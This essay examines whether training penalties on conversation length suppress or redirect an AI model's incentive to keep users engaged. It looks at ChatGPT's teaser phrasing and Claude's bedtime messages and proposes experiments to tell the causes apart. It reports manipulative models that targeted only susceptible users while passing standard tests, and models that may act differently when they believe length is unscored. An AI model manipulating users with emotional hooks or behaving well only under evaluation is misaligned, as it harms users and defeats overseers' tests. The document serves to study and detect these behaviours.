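A direct test would need four versions of one assistant, trained with and without the penalty and with and without an engagement reward. If the penalty makes emotional hooks more common, it should do so mainly when the reward includes engagement. General tests of the finished models might miss this effect. The manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, partly because they could behave normally with most people and manipulate only susceptible users, even when these were just 2% of the total.

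The simulated users would have to be able to leave, which *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) describes as a requirement for a faithful simulation. This makes the analysis harder, because if one version of the assistant drives away impatient users by the fifth turn, any difference at the tenth turn could come from the users who remain as well as from the assistant. Counting hooks over all the conversations that started would avoid this.

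The simulated users would have to resist pressure as real people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that a simulator whose customers give in to sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish. *UserLM-R1* (2026) provides 220 test cases for this, in which an agent uses tactics such as false urgency to try to make a simulated user give up a goal or accept a worse deal. The simulation would also have to continue for days after the goodbye, since a 13-word hook has its effect only after the assistant has sent it.

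## What an assistant's behaviour shows about its incentives

Without such an experiment, people often guess at an assistant's reward from its behaviour. They suspect a reward for engagement if it keeps promising one more thing, or a company's wish to save money if it tries to end the conversation. Two cases from 2026, one of each kind, show how little evidence supports such guesses.

Behaviour that looks like the result of a reward can also come from the text the model first learned from, or from its system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. Suppose 60% of assistants trained with an engagement reward end their replies with teasers, but so do 40% of those trained without one. If half of all assistants were trained with such a reward, seeing an assistant use teasers raises the probability that it was one of them from 50% to only 60%.

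### ChatGPT's teasers

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), the update "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" or "I can tell you these three things that…". In the entry, OpenAI doesn't explain where the phrasing came from, or whether it had changed the model's training or only its instructions.

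*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a forum post by a researcher about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that these teasers probably came from an instruction in the system prompt. An engagement reward is another obvious possible explanation, because the teasers resemble the promise of one more thing that kept people talking longest in the farewell study. The researcher put everyday questions to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without a system prompt, and none of the 864 replies contained a teaser. There were also none in 450 replies from GPT-5 models to "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers on the ChatGPT website. The teasers seemed to appear in several models at once and later vanish from all of them together, which a shared instruction would explain more easily than separate training runs.

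The test's finding of no teasers is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 126 of the 864 replies came from GPT-5.3. If 2% of that model's replies contained teasers, a sample of that size would still include none about 8% of the time. GPT-5-mini, which judged the replies, labelled three as teasers, but the author read those three and overruled it. The account of when the teasers appeared and disappeared relies on social media posts, and OpenAI's note mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant.

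OpenAI may also have changed the model itself before the author did the runs without a system prompt. The author could still produce teasers on the website on 16 March but not on 17 March. The author gives no dates for the runs without a system prompt, but some of them used GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 18 March, and the GPT-5.3 runs may have taken place at about the same time.

The result also depends on what counts as a teaser. OpenAI's examples include "If you want…", which can also begin an ordinary offer of help. The forum test counted offers of related work separately. Without any system prompt, they appeared in 70.6% of replies from GPT-5.4 mini and 19.0% of those from GPT-5.3, compared with 16 to 18% for three Claude models and 6 to 7% for two Gemini models. Training may therefore have produced a tendency to offer further help, which an instruction then turned into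 teasers. The author allows for something like this. But that tendency wouldn't establish an engagement reward, because annotators comparing single replies might simply like an offer of help.

In May, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant, which the company says gives tighter answers and asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. A length penalty could cause this, but so could new instructions or annotators who dislike such questions.

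### Claude's bedtime advice

Users made the opposite complaint about Claude, Anthropic's assistant, which told people to stop working or go to sleep, sometimes several times in one night. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes hundreds of such reports on Reddit, going back months. Some users thought the advice considerate. Others found it annoying, partly because Claude often had the time wrong, and one complained that it told them to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning. *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (PCWorld, 2026) traces the behaviour back to at least March and cites reports of it in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

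Sam McAllister of Anthropic called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, but that term doesn't explain the behaviour. Outsiders have proposed five causes. One of them, a filling context window, is supported by evidence of a related behaviour, but no evidence directly connects any of the five to these messages.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating what people write in similar situations in its training text. This fits the advice Claude gave at breakfast time, since it could have been reacting to talk of a long day's work rather than the time. But other companies presumably train on similar text, so this alone doesn't explain why the complaints were about Claude.

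Other people suspected that Anthropic was trying to protect users' wellbeing. Anthropic does use both instructions and reinforcement learning to shape how Claude handles sensitive conversations, and a model rewarded for showing concern in a crisis might also show it to someone who is just up late.

Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI lab, suggested that Claude's system prompt might be behind the messages. The published instructions offer little support for this or for the wellbeing theory. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells Claude to care about people's wellbeing but contains nothing about sleep or breaks. It also mentions a reminder that Anthropic can add to a user's message in a long conversation, but doesn't give its wording. The prompt dates from September and is for a later model.

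Derikiants also thought that Claude might wrap things up with a "good night" when its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is nearly full. Anthropic has seen similar behaviour in agents working on long tasks, where some models finish too early as they approach their perceived context limit. The company calls this "context anxiety".

Finishing a task early is different from telling a person to go to bed. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, both models can take in a million tokens on its developer platform, far more than an evening's chat would fill. The limit in the chat app may be lower, and a model may misjudge how close it is. *Claude Context Window*, a software vendor's guide, lists Sonnet 4.6 but no Opus model among those that receive a running count of their remaining tokens, yet Opus users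 also reported being told to go to bed.

The remaining theory is that Anthropic wanted to save computation. DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026) mentions several outages that year as demand grew, so the company had a possible motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers the theory unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person uses it, and because Anthropic had recently arranged more computing capacity.

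But a token penalty could favour bedtime advice even if the model had no information about usage. At 0.0005 per token, a 20-token suggestion to get some sleep lowers the reward by 0.01. If the user would otherwise carry on for another 1,000 tokens, ending the conversation avoids a penalty of 0.50. The suggestion therefore raises the expected reward if it makes the user more than 2 percentage points more likely to leave, assuming the rest of the conversation would have earned no other reward. However, there is no evidence that Anthropic used such a penalty, and telling someone three times to go to bed while they stay at the keyboard only adds text.

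### Instructions that resemble a reward

An assistant's instructions can produce the same behaviour as a length penalty. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compares two prompts that Anthropic published. In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to keep its responses concise, to attempt a request that lacks minor details instead of interviewing the user first, and not to try to elicit another turn if the user is ready to stop. An observer who saw only the conversations could easily conclude that Anthropic had penalized tokens and turns in training.

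The September prompt also lets Claude spread an answer over several turns and mention that it has more to add. An outside observer could mistake this for a teaser meant to prolong the conversation.

An instruction may still be indirect evidence about the trained model, since a company has little reason to forbid something the model never does. Willison reads the line about users who are ready to leave as an attempt to make Claude less pushy. He also assumes that Anthropic dropped some older lines because the new model no longer had the habits they were meant to correct. If he is right, Opus 4.7 had some tendency to keep users in the conversation, but the prompt doesn't show where that tendency came from. The published prompts also leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

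Running a model without its system prompt also can't fully separate the effects of instructions from those of training. ChatGPT once had a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI attributed, PCWorld reports, to instructions for a "nerdy" personality that had leaked into the training of later models. An instruction can therefore affect the behaviour of a model that never receives it. The teasers could in principle have spread in the same way, in which case a later test without a prompt would have found them even if no reward had ever favoured engagement.

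### Tests that could tell the causes apart

A developer who controls the training could find out much more. The table shows what to expect if the penalty suppresses the incentive to prolong a dialogue, if it redirects that incentive to something the penalty doesn't count, and if the assistant only has a habit that the reward never favoured. A hook here is a short message that plays on curiosity or emotion to keep someone talking or bring them back.

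| Test | Suppression | Redirection | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with several penalty weights | Above some weight, needless turns and hooks both become rare | Above some weight, needless turns become rare but hooks don't | Even a small penalty reduces needless turns, while hooks stay as common as before training |
| Track return visits | People return when they have a new task | People return more often without being better served | No difference between weights |
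| Compare replies at the same point in a conversation | Fewer hooks with the penalty | As many hooks with the penalty, or more | As many hooks as before training |
| Check on users later | Results as good, in less time | Users leave satisfied but do worse later | Hooks make no difference between weights |
| Tell the model that length doesn't count | Conversations stay short | More needless turns, perhaps fewer hooks | No difference |

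To compare penalty weights, a developer needs to use the same starting model, tasks and system prompt each time, and to train several times at each weight to allow for chance. Suppose the penalties are 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 per turn. If something else in the reward adds 0.06 for every needless turn, the assistant should keep padding the dialogue at 0.02 and 0.04 and stop at 0.08. If padding is only a habit that the reward doesn't encourage, a penalty of 0.02 should already reduce it, as long as the model sometimes stops on time during training, so that those shorter dialogues can earn a higher reward than the padded ones.

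Because group-relative training magnifies small reward differences, the change would probably be abrupt. A developer who tried only 0.02 and 0.04 would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the padding was unrelated to the reward.

A simulated user can't show where that point lies for real people. The value of 0.06 depends on how readily people respond to a needless turn, and in a simulation this only reflects how patient the simulated user is.

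### Counting what the penalty leaves out

Hooks that remain equally common at every penalty weight could be a sign of redirection or of habit. Measuring how common they were before reinforcement learning helps to tell which. If 10% of the model's replies to a goodbye contain a hook both before and after training, training probably didn't encourage them. If the share rises to 30% at every weight, including zero, training did encourage them and the penalty didn't prevent the increase.

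The result also depends on whether hooks are counted per conversation or per word. Suppose an assistant uses two hooks in a typical 1,000-word conversation without a penalty, and 1.5 in a typical 500-word conversation with one. The number per conversation has fallen by a quarter, but the number per 1,000 words has risen from two to three. Reporting only the number per 1,000 words would suggest redirection, even though users met fewer hooks in each conversation. A fair test would report both numbers, along with how long the hooks kept people talking.

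Return visits need sorting by reason, because an unsolved problem also brings people back. If a penalty raises the share of users who return the next day from 30% to 36%, and all of the increase comes from people with the same unsolved problem, the penalty has made the assistant give up too early. Simulated users are almost no help with this, because they have no real time to spend and any return visit is the simulator's guess about what a person would do.

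Conversations of equal length are hard to compare across versions of an assistant, because different users may have stayed that long with each version. A developer can avoid this by giving each version the same first five turns of a conversation and having it write the next reply. Raters can then look for hooks without knowing which version wrote each reply. The five turns can come from recordings of real conversations, so the comparison needs no simulated user. Only a test with real people, like the farewell study, can show whether a hook keeps people talking.

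### Asking again a week later

A follow-up can check whether the program still runs, whether the traveller had a valid ticket, or whether the student could solve the next problem alone. Evaluators should also record satisfaction at the end of the conversation, because redirection could make it differ from the later outcome. An assistant that sounds too certain may leave people satisfied that day but worse off a week later, whereas one that only stops too soon will often leave them dissatisfied immediately.

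Such a study needs about 2,900 users for each version of the assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level. About 290 per version are enough to detect a fall to 70%. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants for three assistants, so a study of that size could miss a loss that would matter to many people. Users who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who don't.

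Simulated users can stand in for people when success can be checked independently, such as by running hidden tests on a program. They can't show whether a person later regretted the advice or was glad of an hour's company.

### Telling the model whether length counts

A tester can also give the finished assistant the same conversation twice, saying once that length will count towards a score and once that it won't. If the assistant has lost the tendency to prolong, the statement should make no difference. If it has only learned that length is penalised, it may start padding again when told that length won't count. An assistant that had switched from needless turns to hooks might then return to needless turns.

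Models also follow hints, and "length will count" sounds like a request to be brief. The tester therefore has to give the same statements to a version trained without a length penalty. Suppose that version averages seven turns when told that length counts and eight when told it doesn't, while the penalized version averages five and eight. Following the hint could account for one turn of the penalized version's three-turn difference, and the other two probably come from the penalty.

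If neither version changes its behaviour in response to the statement, the penalty may have removed the tendency, the behaviour may have been a habit all along, or the model may not have believed the statement. Disbelief is more likely when the users are simulated. A model that met only simulated users while length was penalized may take their writing style as a sign that length is still penalized, whatever the tester says, and may behave differently with a real person.
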